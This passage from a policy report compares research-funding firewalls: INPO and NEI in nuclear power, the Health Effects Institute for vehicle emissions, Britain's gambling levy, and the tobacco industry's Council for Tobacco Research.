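| Work | Inspects plants, supports training, shares operating data | Promotes policies that help the nuclear industry |
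| Members | 22 companies licensed to run or build US reactors | About 300 companies and organisations worldwide |
| Board | INPO's chief executive and members' chief executives | Up to 60 people from reactor licensees and other members |
| Staff | About 300 permanent, plus 60 to 70 on loan from industry | Led by ten senior officers |

The boards of NEI and INPO draw on some of the same people. NEI's chairman runs Entergy and its vice chairman runs Vistra, both of which operate reactors. Some people sit on NEI's board because of the job they hold. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, got a new interim chief executive in 2026, he joined the board "by role" (NEI, 2026). Jeffrey Lyash, who ran the Authority in 2024, chaired INPO's board that year, according to INPO's *Learn About Us*. The head of one utility can therefore help to govern both the inspectors at INPO and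 the lobbyists at NEI. That person could carry what he learned in one boardroom into the other without either organisation's staff breaking a rule.

People also move between the organisations at lower levels. Holtec International, a nuclear technology company, lists a member of the training accreditation board who earlier chaired an NEI advisory council. Employees on loan from utilities and similar organisations make up about a third of INPO's technical staff, and they typically stay 18 to 24 months before going back. They bring current knowledge of how plants run, and they usually have no reason to protect a rival's plant from a bad grade. But an employee who expects to return to a utility may be slow to support a standard that would cost that utility a lot.

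INPO has a rule against taking part in "public, media, or legislative activities to promote nuclear power". INPO says such work could damage its credibility and endanger its tax status. The rule covers publicity as well as lobbying, but it doesn't keep INPO out of policy. INPO regularly joins industry-led groups that discuss specific regulatory issues with the NRC, and its programmes can affect what the NRC decides to require. In *Meeting with INPO* (1982), NRC staff reported reaching "essential agreement" with INPO on making its radiation-protection work compatible with the purpose of a federal rulemaking. The NRC also accepts INPO's accreditation process as a way to meet its training requirements. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority to INPO.

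Legal separation also cannot stop others from using INPO's reputation. NEI presents the founding of INPO as one of the changes that made the industry safer after Three Mile Island. In 2026 Nieh justified several NRC plans, including one for fewer plant inspections, by arguing that the industry's own safety culture was extremely robust. INPO's record can support the case for lighter regulation without any lobbying by INPO. The argument may be right, since inspecting a well-run plant less often can be sensible. But it makes the accuracy of INPO's private judgements important to public policy.

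### Research: the two electricity institutes

Utilities separate research from lobbying in much the same way. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit, studies how to produce and deliver electricity. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned electric companies, lobbies for them. Many utilities fund both. INPO's *our Partners* calls EPRI "independent" and describes NEI as the industry's policy organisation. These descriptions fit the legal structure, but EPRI's nuclear work shows how closely the organisations can cooperate.

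EPRI was involved in safety work from the start. After Three Mile Island, the utilities set up a Nuclear Safety Analysis Center to recommend technical corrections, and its director came from EPRI, according to the National Academies. A later problem with steam generators shows how the industry's organisations divide the work. Steam generators contain thousands of thin tubes, and in the 1980s leaks and ruptures in these tubes repeatedly forced plants to stop producing power. Through an EPRI programme, the industry wrote detailed guidance on how to test the tubes and assess damage. In 1995 the industry asked INPO to check whether plants were following the guidance, and INPO began its visits the next year. This work is now part of a wider industry initiative on ageing materials, which is based on a guideline issued by NEI, the lobbying organisation.

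This coordination has a legitimate reason, since companies with cracked tubes need all three organisations to agree on what to do. But it brings researchers and lobbyists together regularly over technical questions, some of which involve money. A list of joint projects by PWROG and BWROG (2025), two groups of reactor owners, assigns work on "power uprates" to EPRI, NEI and the owners' groups. An uprate raises how much power an existing reactor may produce, and the list links the project to federal tax credits. EPRI could study the engineering while NEI deals with the taxes, and the list is no evidence that NEI influenced any finding. Still, the engineers who work out how much extra power is safe are in a joint project with an organisation that wants the industry to grow.

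The owners' groups also list the "elimination of redundancy between industry groups" as a goal. The nuclear industry gave up the savings of a shared organisation when it set up separate bodies, and it still has reason to recover some of those savings through closer coordination.

### Did the plants become safer?

Plant performance improved a great deal after 1979. According to INPO, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have produced at full power, and its reactor shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 per cent, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to about a seventh of their 1980s level. The NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its highest performance category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering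 International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

High output is better evidence of reliability than of safety, because a plant can run smoothly while a dangerous fault develops. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found severe corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO partly blamed a weak safety culture and called the episode a defining moment for the industry. The plant's owner, like every other operator, was a member of INPO, whose regular evaluations did not prevent the damage.

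It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined at the beginning, so there are no non-members to compare. A 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Camacho describes, modelled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But federal regulation became stricter in the same period. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces nuclear safety culture to the protest movements, whose members learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds signs that plants became safer because the industry lost the friendly political and regulatory environment it had enjoyed since 1954. These explanations are compatible, because utilities under pressure from protesters and regulators had more reason to listen to INPO.

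Even if INPO deserves much of the credit, its success doesn't show that separation from the lobbyists was necessary, because a single organisation might have inspected plants just as well. The better argument for separation is that INPO's evaluations depend on plant employees speaking frankly about what goes wrong. INPO says they do so because they trust it to use the information privately and constructively. Engineers might say less if they expected NEI's staff to read their comments ahead of a congressional hearing.

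### Why utilities accepted strict inspection

*Hostages of Each Other*, by Joseph Rees, gives the best-known explanation of why self-regulation worked in this industry. Drawing on well over a hundred interviews, Rees describes appalling safety practices before Three Mile Island and a transformation afterwards in which INPO was a major force. He argues that utilities are hostages of each other because a serious accident at one plant can turn the public and the government against every company that owns a reactor. Each utility therefore has a selfish reason to want the others inspected strictly. Rees calls the result "communitarian regulation".

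The threat of government action matters too in Rees's account. INPO can rely on private grades and conversations between chief executives because a utility that ignores them may have to deal with the NRC, which can fine it or shut its reactor. (The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would start without an agency above it.)

Utilities have good reason to fear sharing the blame for someone else's accident. Camacho writes that the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan stopped an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and spurred Germany to abandon it. If Rees is right, this fear probably also protected INPO from its funders' politics. The utilities needed accurate inspections more than favourable ones, because a flattering evaluation of one plant might help the industry in Washington but would leave the other utilities exposed to a plant that was more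 dangerous than they thought. The legal separation may have lasted mainly because the funders had little to gain by undermining it.

Both of Rees's conditions came under strain in 2026. Dozens of new companies, many from Silicon Valley, want to build reactors with novel designs. In April, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors was in INPO's supplier programme. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework before the company knew how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Morris said that newcomers who had not seen INPO's benefits were more likely to regard it as red tape. But Oklo, another start-up, hopes to enter the supplier programme, and in July TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company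 to join INPO*. If the rest stay outside, the older utilities could suffer from an accident at a start-up's reactor that they had no chance to inspect.

At the same time, the government is inspecting less. The NRC has proposed cutting the procedures in its basic inspection programme from 47 to 30, and in July 2025 it began inspecting the minimum number of samples that each procedure allows. These changes could weaken the safety culture that Nieh cites in defence of such cuts if that culture depends partly on fear of a strict regulator, as Rees's account implies.

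### Secrecy and the Critical Mass case

INPO's members are not allowed to share its reports outside their companies, and they are expected to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits. INPO shares general lessons throughout the industry but treats the details of each plant's evaluation as private. Since 1982 it has given some of its reports to the NRC, which raised the question of whether the public could get them from the NRC.

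In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group that campaigned on nuclear safety, asked the NRC for a set of INPO reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, citing the act's exemption for confidential commercial information, and the group sued. According to the Department of Justice, a trial court sided with the NRC in 1986, reasoning that releasing the reports would make it harder for the agency to get such information. In *Critical Mass Energy Project, Appellant v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Ginsburg, 1987), the appeals court found that the NRC had not proved this and sent the case back for more evidence.

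The main question was then whether INPO and its members, if they lost, might stop giving the NRC their reports or make them less frank. The NRC also argued that publication would create "antagonism" and so make it less effective, as the Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1991) recounts. The trial court accepted this argument, but the appeals court again reversed its decision in 1991. In August 1992, the full appeals court reheard the case and ruled that the NRC could withhold the reports (ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992)). It held that information a company gives the government voluntarily is confidential if the company would not normally release it to the public.

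The ruling lets INPO show the regulator a critical report without also showing it to newspapers and opposing lawyers, so the regulator probably sees more than it otherwise would. However, people who live near a plant with a poor grade have no right to learn the grade from INPO. Outside researchers cannot compare the grades with later accidents, or check whether INPO is more lenient towards the companies whose executives sit on its board. The NRC's published ratings give the public a partial check, but they measure compliance and leave out much of what INPO examines.

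Secrecy does less harm to an inspection programme than it would to a research programme. A plant manager can fix a faulty valve after reading a confidential report, which makes the plant safer even if nobody else sees the report. If only the funders can read a study, other scientists cannot correct it and legislators cannot use it to write a law. A research programme could copy INPO's separate staff and its ban on promotion, but it would need to publish its findings.

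## Research chosen by someone other than the funder: vehicle emissions and gambling

INPO's members pay for its inspections, sit on its board and keep its reports to themselves. A research programme can take companies' money but keep them off its board. Outsiders then choose the questions and the researchers, and publish the results whether or not the companies like them. American research on vehicle pollution has followed roughly this design since 1980, with government and manufacturers sharing the cost. Great Britain adopted another version for gambling in April 2025, when a compulsory levy replaced the industry's donations and public bodies took over the spending.

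### How the Health Effects Institute works

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates vehicle emissions in the United States, set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI) with the car industry in 1980. If a study found that exhaust was more harmful than previously thought, the EPA had grounds for a stricter limit, which manufacturers would have to pay to meet. Because their interests were opposed, each side could dismiss research that the other had funded. They agreed to share HEI's costs equally and leave the scientific decisions to people who worked for neither.

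The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* lists as sponsors the EPA and 19 makers of cars, trucks and engines, including Ford, Toyota and Cummins. Many of the carmakers belong to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association that lobbies on emissions rules, so HEI shares funders with a lobbying group, as the nuclear and beef programmes do.

Sponsors have no seats on the Health Effects Institute's board. The institute lists 11 serving members, including six current or retired academics and a former state environmental official. None works for the EPA or a vehicle maker. The first chairman, who served until 2001, was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had ordered fired.

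Sponsors have a say in who joins the board, however. When the Health Effects Institute added two members in August 2020, it announced that the industry and EPA sponsors had approved them first. One of them, Richard Meserve, now chairs the board. If both sides must approve a candidate, neither can fill the board with its allies, but a scientist who has annoyed either side may never get a seat.

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) divides the scientific work between two committees, according to *HEI's Research and Review Processes*. The Research Committee chooses a topic and invites scientists to apply for funding. A temporary panel judges the scientific quality of the applications, the committee selects those that would fit together as a programme, and the board reviews both the selection and how the committee made it. HEI monitors the research through progress reports and site visits. The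 Research Committee's involvement ends when the researchers submit their final report.

The Review Committee, whose members had no part in choosing or supervising the research, then writes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses. HEI publishes the commentary and the report together, free of charge, whether the findings are positive or negative. The committees are separate because people who picked a study and spent years guiding it will want it to look like money well spent, and they would have this conflict of interest even if no company had funded the study.

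Sponsors of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) take no part in selecting, overseeing or evaluating studies, but they do help to set the agenda. HEI consulted them, along with other officials, companies and non-governmental organisations, for its *Strategic Plan 2025–2030* (2025). In such a consultation, a carmaker could argue that HEI should spend more on tyre dust, which electric cars also produce, and less on exhaust, and the EPA could argue the opposite. The firewall is therefore weaker for research questions than for grants, though outsiders on the Research Committee still make the final decision.

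HEI's annual report raises doubt about whether the rule against sponsors evaluating research was followed in HEI Energy, a separate programme on pollution from oil and gas wells. The programme's sponsors include the EPA, ConocoPhillips, Halliburton and ExxonMobil. The 2025 peer reviewers thanked in the report include employees of ExxonMobil, the EPA and the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association. They may only have commented on a literature review or a planning document, and HEI's committees would still have made the decisions. HEI could remove the doubt by listing what each person reviewed.

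HEI's findings have sometimes pleased manufacturers and sometimes not. In 2015 it reported that rats that breathed exhaust from new, cleaner diesel engines for most of their lives did not develop lung tumours from it. In February 2025 it published a study in which Perry Hystad of Oregon State University and his colleagues found that national tailpipe rules had probably reduced harm to newborns, while short-term local measures against congestion had made little difference. A programme that existed to defend carmakers would have had little reason to fund a study of tailpipe rules.

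### The reanalysis of 2000

HEI's best-known project was a check of two studies by other researchers. The studies provided much of the scientific case for the EPA's first limits on fine particles, set in 1997. These particles are less than 2.5 micrometres across and travel deep into the lungs. Harvard's Six Cities Study followed 8,111 American adults for 14 to 16 years. The other study used American Cancer Society records on about 550,000 adults, of whom roughly 295,000 lived in the 50 metropolitan areas that had measurements of fine particles. Both studies found that people in more polluted places died sooner, even after allowing for smoking and other differences.

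The new limits would be expensive to meet, and industry groups and lawmakers questioned whether the studies were reliable. Critics wanted the raw data, but Harvard would not release them publicly because the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. The critics therefore could not check the results themselves, and a check by the original researchers would not have persuaded them. Harvard asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis, and the American Cancer Society cooperated.

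HEI appointed an expert panel to oversee the project, and the panel chose a team led by Daniel Krewski, a statistician at the University of Ottawa. Krewski's team got access to the confidential records that the critics had not seen. It first compared samples of the original questionnaires and death certificates with the computer files, then repeated the original calculations. Next it tested whether the conclusions held under different assumptions, for example about smoking, occupation, local climate and other pollutants. Reviewers who had not supervised the work assessed the results before HEI published them in 2000.

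The repeated calculations gave almost the same results. The table shows how much higher the death rate was in the most polluted place than in the least polluted one.

| Study | Difference in fine particles, micrograms per cubic metre | Original estimate | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Cities | 18.6 | 26% higher | 28% higher |
| American Cancer Society | 24.5 | 17% higher | 18% higher |

The 28 per cent figure means that a person in the most polluted of the six cities was about 1.28 times as likely to die in a given year as a person in the least polluted, if the two were alike in age, sex, smoking and the other characteristics the researchers measured. The audit found mistakes, including a programming error that had dropped around one per cent of the follow-up time from the Six Cities data, but correcting that error barely changed the result.

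The second stage produced more findings that critics could use. The link between particles and death was stronger among people with less education, and the team could not fully explain why. In the American Cancer Society data, sulphur dioxide, a gas that comes mainly from burning coal and oil, was also associated with higher mortality. The association with fine particles weakened when the team included sulphur dioxide in the calculations. HEI published these findings together with the confirmation.

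Vehicle makers had helped to fund HEI, whose reanalysis could have discredited a costly regulation but instead strengthened the case for it. This is good evidence that their money did not determine the result. It is weaker evidence that HEI is independent of the EPA, which got the result it wanted. HEI could answer a sceptic in industry by pointing out that the EPA didn't choose the team or do the calculations, and that the report contained findings the agency's opponents could use. A reanalysis can catch coding errors and fragile statistics, but it can't supply important information about the participants that the original researchers failed to measure.

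The independent reanalysis answered the question of whether the numbers were right, but it did not end the political argument, because opponents of the limits could still object that the data were secret. In 2018 the EPA, under new leadership, proposed to restrict its own use of studies whose raw data were not public, which could have affected both of these studies. It issued a final rule in January 2021, and a federal court struck the rule down a few weeks later.

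### What happens when one sponsor pays less

The independence of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) from industry depends partly on the government contributing about as much money as industry does. HEI describes its funding from the two as "balanced" on one version of its website and as "joint" in an almost identical passage in *About HEI*, which fits the recent accounts better.

In the year to June 2025, the EPA's grants for HEI's air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while contributions from industry stayed at about $5.3 million. The EPA's payments for energy research more than doubled to $5.1 million, so its total funding for HEI rose. But the energy money came under separate contracts and does not replace a grant for studying traffic pollution.

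The exact balance in vehicle research cannot be calculated from these accounts, because HEI does not divide the industry money between programmes and some of it comes from oil and gas companies. If all the industry money had gone to the air pollution programme, the EPA's share of the two sponsors' money there would have fallen from 45 per cent to 30 per cent in a year. If some of it went to energy research, the real balance was more even than that.

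The 2025 accounts also make it possible to estimate what would happen if one sponsor left and nothing else changed.

| Scenario | HEI's revenue | EPA's share | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual, year to June 2025 | $13.3 million | 56% | 40% |
| EPA ends its air pollution grants | $11.0 million | 47% | 48% |
| EPA ends all its payments | $5.9 million | 0% | 89% |
| Industry ends its contributions | $8.0 million | 92% | 0% |

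If the EPA ended only its air pollution grants, HEI's vehicle emissions programme would lose its main government sponsor, and vehicle manufacturers would be paying for most of it. HEI's overall funding would still appear almost perfectly balanced, so a reader who checked only the totals would miss the change.

HEI could not cover such a loss for long. It spent $15.7 million in the year to June 2025, about $2.5 million more than it received, and its net assets had fallen from $10.6 million to $5.9 million in two years. Donors had restricted the use of most of what remained. HEI would quickly have to cut studies or find another sponsor, and the sponsor that stayed would have more influence over the next five-year plan, even under the same rules.

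HEI's prospects for EPA funding in 2026 were mixed. HigherGov, a site that tracks federal awards, lists an EPA grant towards HEI's plan for 2025 to 2030, so the agency had not abandoned the partnership. But the administration proposed cutting the EPA's research programmes from $501.4 million to $299.0 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Proposed Reorganization of Its Office of Research and Development*. The House appropriations committee backed that figure, and its Senate counterpart took a different position. These budget figures don't determine how much HEI will get, but losing two-fifths of its research budget would make it harder for the EPA to pay its half of HEI's funding.

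Equal funding has another weakness that would remain even if the EPA paid its full share. The arrangement protects the science because each sponsor has a reason to object if the other interferes, but that reason disappears when both want the same thing. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and with it the limits on vehicle emissions of those gases. Roll Call's *EPA’s end to endangerment finding eases rules for carmakers* (2026) reports that the agency distributed supportive statements from the head of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation and from Stellantis, an HEI sponsor.

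The regulator and the manufacturers were now on the same side of a major dispute about vehicle emissions. The dispute concerned greenhouse gases, which are not HEI's main subject, and there is no sign that either funder has pressed HEI to change a study. But if they also came to agree that research on exhaust was unwelcome, they could reduce their payments together or favour other topics in the next consultation. HEI's committees could still refuse to alter a finding, but they could not make anyone pay for the next study. The same could happen in any programme that combines government and company money, including the UK's Alignment Project for AI safety.

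### British gambling research before the levy

British gambling companies' licences used to require them to contribute each year to research, prevention or treatment, but set no minimum, so each company decided how much to give. The industry guideline was 0.1 per cent of gross gambling yield, which is what customers stake minus what they win back. A company whose customers lost £50 million in a year was supposed to give £50,000. It could give far less and keep its licence, and some companies reportedly gave as little as £1.

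Most of the money went to a charity called GambleAware, which commissioned research, ran public campaigns and paid for treatment. Its history shows how hard it was to keep donors at a distance. From 2009 one body raised the industry's money and another distributed it, so that the people who dealt with donors would not choose the projects. The two bodies fell out, and in 2012 a single charity, the Responsible Gambling Trust, took over both jobs. Its chairman, Neil Goulden, for a time also chaired the Association of British Bookmakers, which lobbied for betting shops.

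The trust later removed industry figures from its board and renamed itself GambleAware. This dealt with its trustees' conflict of interest, but the donors still decided how much to give, when, and to whom. In 2019, as politicians discussed a compulsory levy, five of the largest companies promised to raise their contributions to 1 per cent of gross gambling yield by 2023. They also pledged £100 million for treatment, which they first planned to distribute through a separate body and in 2020 agreed to give to GambleAware.

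Voluntary funding also made some people reluctant to use the services it paid for. In 2022 the National Health Service in England stopped accepting GambleAware's money for its gambling clinics, partly because patients were uneasy about industry-funded treatment. Two years later campaigners complained to the Charity Commission, the regulator of English charities, that GambleAware's messages put too much responsibility on gamblers and too little on the products. The commission did not find wrongdoing.

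GambleAware had called for a compulsory levy that many of its donors had resisted for years, which makes it unlikely that donors dictated its positions. The stronger criticism was that outsiders could not tell whether the charity had avoided a particular study for fear of losing money, and GambleAware had no good way to prove it hadn't.

### How the levy works

In 2005, Parliament gave ministers the power to impose a gambling levy, but governments left it unused for almost twenty years. The levy took effect on 6 April 2025. Every company with a gambling licence pays a share of its gross gambling yield or an equivalent measure, at a rate that depends on the type of gambling.

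| Type of gambling business | Levy rate |
|---|---|
| Online betting, casino games and bingo | 1.1% |
| Betting shops and casinos | 0.5% |
| Other venues and smaller sectors, such as arcades, bingo halls and charity lotteries | 0.1% or 0.2% |

The government set higher rates for kinds of gambling it associated with more harm, and also took account of the cost of running physical premises. The online company in the earlier example, with £50 million in customers' losses, would owe £550,000 rather than the suggested £50,000. Payment is a condition of holding a licence, so a company that refuses can lose the right to operate.

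The Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, collects the money, and the government has fixed how to divide it:

- Research gets 20 per cent, through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that distributes most of the government's grants to universities.
- Prevention gets 30 per cent, through the health department's Office for Health Improvement and Disparities in England and through the Scottish and Welsh governments.
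- Treatment gets 50 per cent, through the National Health Service in England and its counterparts in Scotland and Wales.

A board of government officials oversees the spending, and the industry has no vote. This is the main difference from the American beef levy, which cattle producers and importers spend through their own board. Forcing companies to pay for research does not make it independent if they also control how the money is spent.

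For research, British law adds a second barrier, between scientists and ministers. The Higher Education and Research Act 2017 refers to the Haldane principle, under which experts rather than ministers should judge individual research proposals. A minister can allot a fifth of the levy to gambling research but, if UKRI follows the principle, cannot withdraw the grant for a particular study of betting advertisements.

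The first payments fell due in the autumn of 2025. The government had expected the levy to raise up to £100 million a year, and the first round reportedly brought in close to £120 million, of which about £24 million would go to research. UKRI opened its first competitions for gambling researchers in 2025, but such studies take years, so it is too early to tell whether public allocation leads to different research questions or better evidence.

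Charities made most of the early complaints. GambleAware announced in July 2025 that it would close by the end of March 2026, and organisations that had relied on it for treatment and prevention work did not know whether or when the new public funders would support them. Treatment providers worried about a gap in services and about losing staff while health officials designed new contracts. These complaints are serious because gamblers who need help cannot wait for contracts to be settled. They show the risk of abolishing an experienced funder before its replacement is fully running, but they don't count against the independence of the new system.

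Gambling companies complained about the cost of the levy, especially those with premises to maintain, and about paying it on top of other taxes. In the November 2025 budget, the government announced that the tax on online casino games would rise from 21 to 40 per cent in April 2026. The industry's trade association, the Betting and Gaming Council, had long argued against a levy by pointing to its members' generosity, with more than £170 million in voluntary contributions over four years. Companies can still advertise what they pay under the new system, but a legal obligation is harder to present as evidence of responsibility.

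### Who can stop the money, pick the questions or block a result

The three arrangements give these powers to different people.

| | HEI | GambleAware before the levy | The gambling levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop paying? | The EPA or any company | Any company could cut its gift to a token sum | Companies cannot; the government can change the levy |
| Who picks the research questions? | HEI's Research Committee, after consulting sponsors | GambleAware, with outside advice | UKRI, within a budget that the government sets |
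| Who can block publication? | HEI itself, though its policy is to publish everything | GambleAware, for reports it commissioned | No company; researchers publish through their universities and journals |

The two systems differ most in the funder's power to stop paying. An HEI sponsor that dislikes a study can leave. Because 19 vehicle and engine makers share the cost, one departure would not do much damage, but a coordinated withdrawal would remove two-fifths of HEI's revenue. A British bookmaker must keep paying the levy for as long as it takes bets, even if it dislikes the research. It could lobby ministers to lower the rate, but that is slower and more public than cancelling a donation, and a lower rate would also benefit its competitors.

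The levy is therefore a stronger firewall against companies than HEI's arrangement, but a weaker one against the government, because there is no second sponsor to object. If the EPA tried to direct HEI's research, the manufacturers would have both the motive and the standing to complain. Gambling duties bring the Treasury more than £3 billion a year, and a government that wanted to protect this revenue could reduce the levy's research share or steer it towards treating individuals and away from studying products. The Haldane principle protects particular grants from ministers, but not the size of the budget.

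HEI has the clearest publication rule. It commits in advance to publishing every study it funds, together with a critique, even if the results are disappointing. UKRI requires open access to the journal articles that result from its grants, but a researcher who finds nothing interesting may never write one. The public then doesn't see the result, even though no company has suppressed it. The levy's research programme could follow HEI and publish a final report on every project.

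### Dependence on the industry's data and revenue

Both programmes still depend on the industries they study. The gambling levy rises and falls with gamblers' losses, so research that helped people gamble less would reduce its own funding, though only slightly. If customers lose £100 less to an online casino, the levy raises £1.10 less, of which 22 pence would have gone to research. UKRI's total budget is billions of pounds a year, and its staff have no reason to protect gambling for the sake of a few million. A treatment charity that depends on levy contracts has more at stake, but no company can punish it for a critical report by withholding a payment.

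Access to data is a harder problem. Air pollution researchers can often avoid it because public monitors measure the air and governments record deaths. Krewski's team needed files from Harvard and the American Cancer Society, but nothing from a car company. Researchers are more dependent on manufacturers when they study a new product. For HEI's diesel study, the manufacturers supplied the engines. Researchers can check that a supplied engine is typical of those on sale, but they can't test one that its maker hasn't released.

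Gambling researchers depend on companies for their most informative evidence, the records of what each customer bet and lost. In a study that GambleAware commissioned, researchers from the National Centre for Social Research and the University of Liverpool analysed about 140,000 online accounts from seven operators. The accounts gave them far more information than a survey would have, since people remember their losses badly. But the operators had to agree to take part, and records from separate companies do not easily show when one person holds accounts with several of them, so someone who loses a moderate amount on each of five sites may look like five moderate gamblers.

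The levy does not solve this, because its regulations cover payment and give researchers no right to account data. A university team can now win public money to study harmful betting patterns, but it must still ask a betting company for the records. The company may refuse, delay, or offer only the data it considers safe. The Gambling Commission can already demand information from licence holders for its own work, so the government could add a duty to share anonymised records with approved researchers.

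## Funders who controlled both sides: tobacco research since 1954

Scientists choose the studies at the Health Effects Institute and under the British gambling levy. In 1954 the American cigarette companies promised much the same arrangement, and they ran a research council on that basis for more than forty years. They also ran the industry's lobby. Lawsuits later forced them to hand over millions of pages of internal documents, so outsiders can compare what they told the public about the council with what they told each other.

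Tobacco is a harder test than cars or gambling because the funders had more to lose. A carmaker can meet a tighter exhaust limit and keep selling cars. If smoking caused cancer, cigarette companies had no comparable fix, and juries might make them pay for the deaths.

### The promise of 1954

By 1953 several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. The heads of the biggest American cigarette companies turned to John W. Hill, who ran a powerful public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded them to support science rather than shun it, in order to spread doubt. In 1954 they founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which they renamed the Council for Tobacco Research ten years later. In newspaper advertisements, they told smokers that it would have an advisory board of scientists with no stake in the cigarette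 business.

The council said it did no research itself. SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*, an entry in a wiki that tracks corporate influence, quotes the council's claim that a Scientific Advisory Board selected the grantees, who had "complete scientific freedom". On paper this looks much like the Health Effects Institute, in that companies supplied the money, outside scientists judged the applications, and university researchers did the work. But the council had no government sponsor to object if the industry interfered, and the industry had a say in who judged the science. *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (Kessler, 2006), the federal ruling against the companies, has a section on how the council selected and approved its board members and scientific director.

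The board did control the ordinary grants, and much of the science it paid for was respectable. In 1991 K. Michael Cummings and colleagues published a survey of scientists the council had funded in 1989. The vast majority believed that smoking is addictive and that it causes serious, often fatal diseases, claims the companies still disputed in public. Yet only one in six said any of their current research examined the health effects of smoking.

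The companies' money evidently hadn't dictated what these scientists believed. The rules seem to have protected individual researchers fairly well, but the programme paid mostly for work on other subjects, such as the basic biology of disease. That work could be honest and useful without embarrassing the cigarette companies.

The companies could use even the honest studies. In May 1972 Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, wrote to its president about the industry's approach over the previous twenty years. The court quoted his memo, which SourceWatch reproduces. Panzer called the approach a "holding strategy" that relied on "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". It also included defending the public's right to smoke and encouraging objective scientific research. As long as respected scientists were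 still at work, the companies could say that the question was open. Stricter rules on grants would not have prevented this, and might have helped the companies by making the programme more credible.

### Special projects, which the lawyers chose

The advisory board had no say over a second set of studies, which the council called special projects. Lawyers for the companies looked for scientists whose work might help the industry in court or before a legislature, and recommended that the companies fund them. The companies approved the recommendations and the council handled the money.

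Before the trial, the U.S. Department of Justice (2003) described this procedure in the findings it asked the court to adopt, with separate sections on how six cigarette makers approved the lawyers' recommendations. Those were one side's allegations, but Kessler later made her own findings about the lawyers' role in special projects. She covered the projects under the heading of joint research that the companies' executives and lawyers directed, along with "witness development" and a series of special accounts that the lawyers ran. A 1978 Philip Morris memo that became evidence in the case recorded a lawyer's explanation that the industry had set up the council as a "shield" and that the council had supplied spokesmen for congressional hearings.

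The cigarette maker Liggett and others argued in their defence that the special projects papers contained no concealed scientific findings and showed no attempt to hide who had paid (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 1997). But a study can be honest and openly funded even if a lawyer chose its author for the answer the author was likely to give. Suppose ninety-five out of a hundred scientists think smoking causes a disease and five doubt it. A lawyer who funds only the five doesn't need to ask any of them to change a word, and a legislator who hears from them will get a badly distorted idea of what scientists think.

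The projects also benefited from the advisory board's good name, because a reader who saw the council credited in a journal article could easily assume that the board had chosen the study. An honest board can therefore make a programme more misleading if its sponsors can also spend money under the same name without going through the board. A ban on council payments that bypassed the board would have prevented this, and an auditor could easily have checked compliance. The lawyers could still have paid scientists from their own accounts, but not in the council's name.

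### The Tobacco Institute and the judgment of 2006

The companies founded the Tobacco Institute in 1958 to handle lobbying and public relations. This gave them one organisation for science and another for politics, as nuclear utilities later had with INPO and NEI, but the separation between the tobacco bodies was much weaker. Kessler made findings on the relationship between the two, and on the research council's own publicity, which included newsletters and press releases. The companies' senior lawyers formed the Tobacco Institute's Committee of Counsel and also dealt with special projects. The people responsible for defending the companies in court and in Congress could therefore steer research without joining the scientific board.

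The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law aimed at organised crime. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury for nine months and issued more than 4,000 findings of fact in 2006. Her later *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2016) summarised her conclusion that the government had shown by "overwhelming evidence" that the companies ran an illegal racketeering enterprise. The blog post *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009) quotes her finding that the defendants had suppressed, concealed and terminated research. An appeals court upheld her finding of liability and almost all of her remedies in 2009, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

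Kessler was ruling on fraud, so she did not have to decide whether a better firewall would have saved the council, but her remedy shows where she drew the line between research and lobbying. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* permanently barred most of the companies from recreating the form or function of the research council, the Tobacco Institute or the Center for Indoor Air Research, but allowed them to engage in otherwise lawful lobbying. Cigarette companies could still argue against a tax or a smoking ban, but not through a successor to the council, which had presented their arguments as disinterested science.

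### A firewall imposed by contract

By then the companies had already closed all three bodies. In November 1998 Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard settled lawsuits by 46 states, which wanted compensation for the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies agreed to pay billions of dollars and accept limits on their lobbying and joint organisations. Because the companies agreed to these limits, the states avoided the constitutional objections that a law imposing them would probably have met. The full text is in R.J. Reynolds' *Master Settlement Agreement* (2024).

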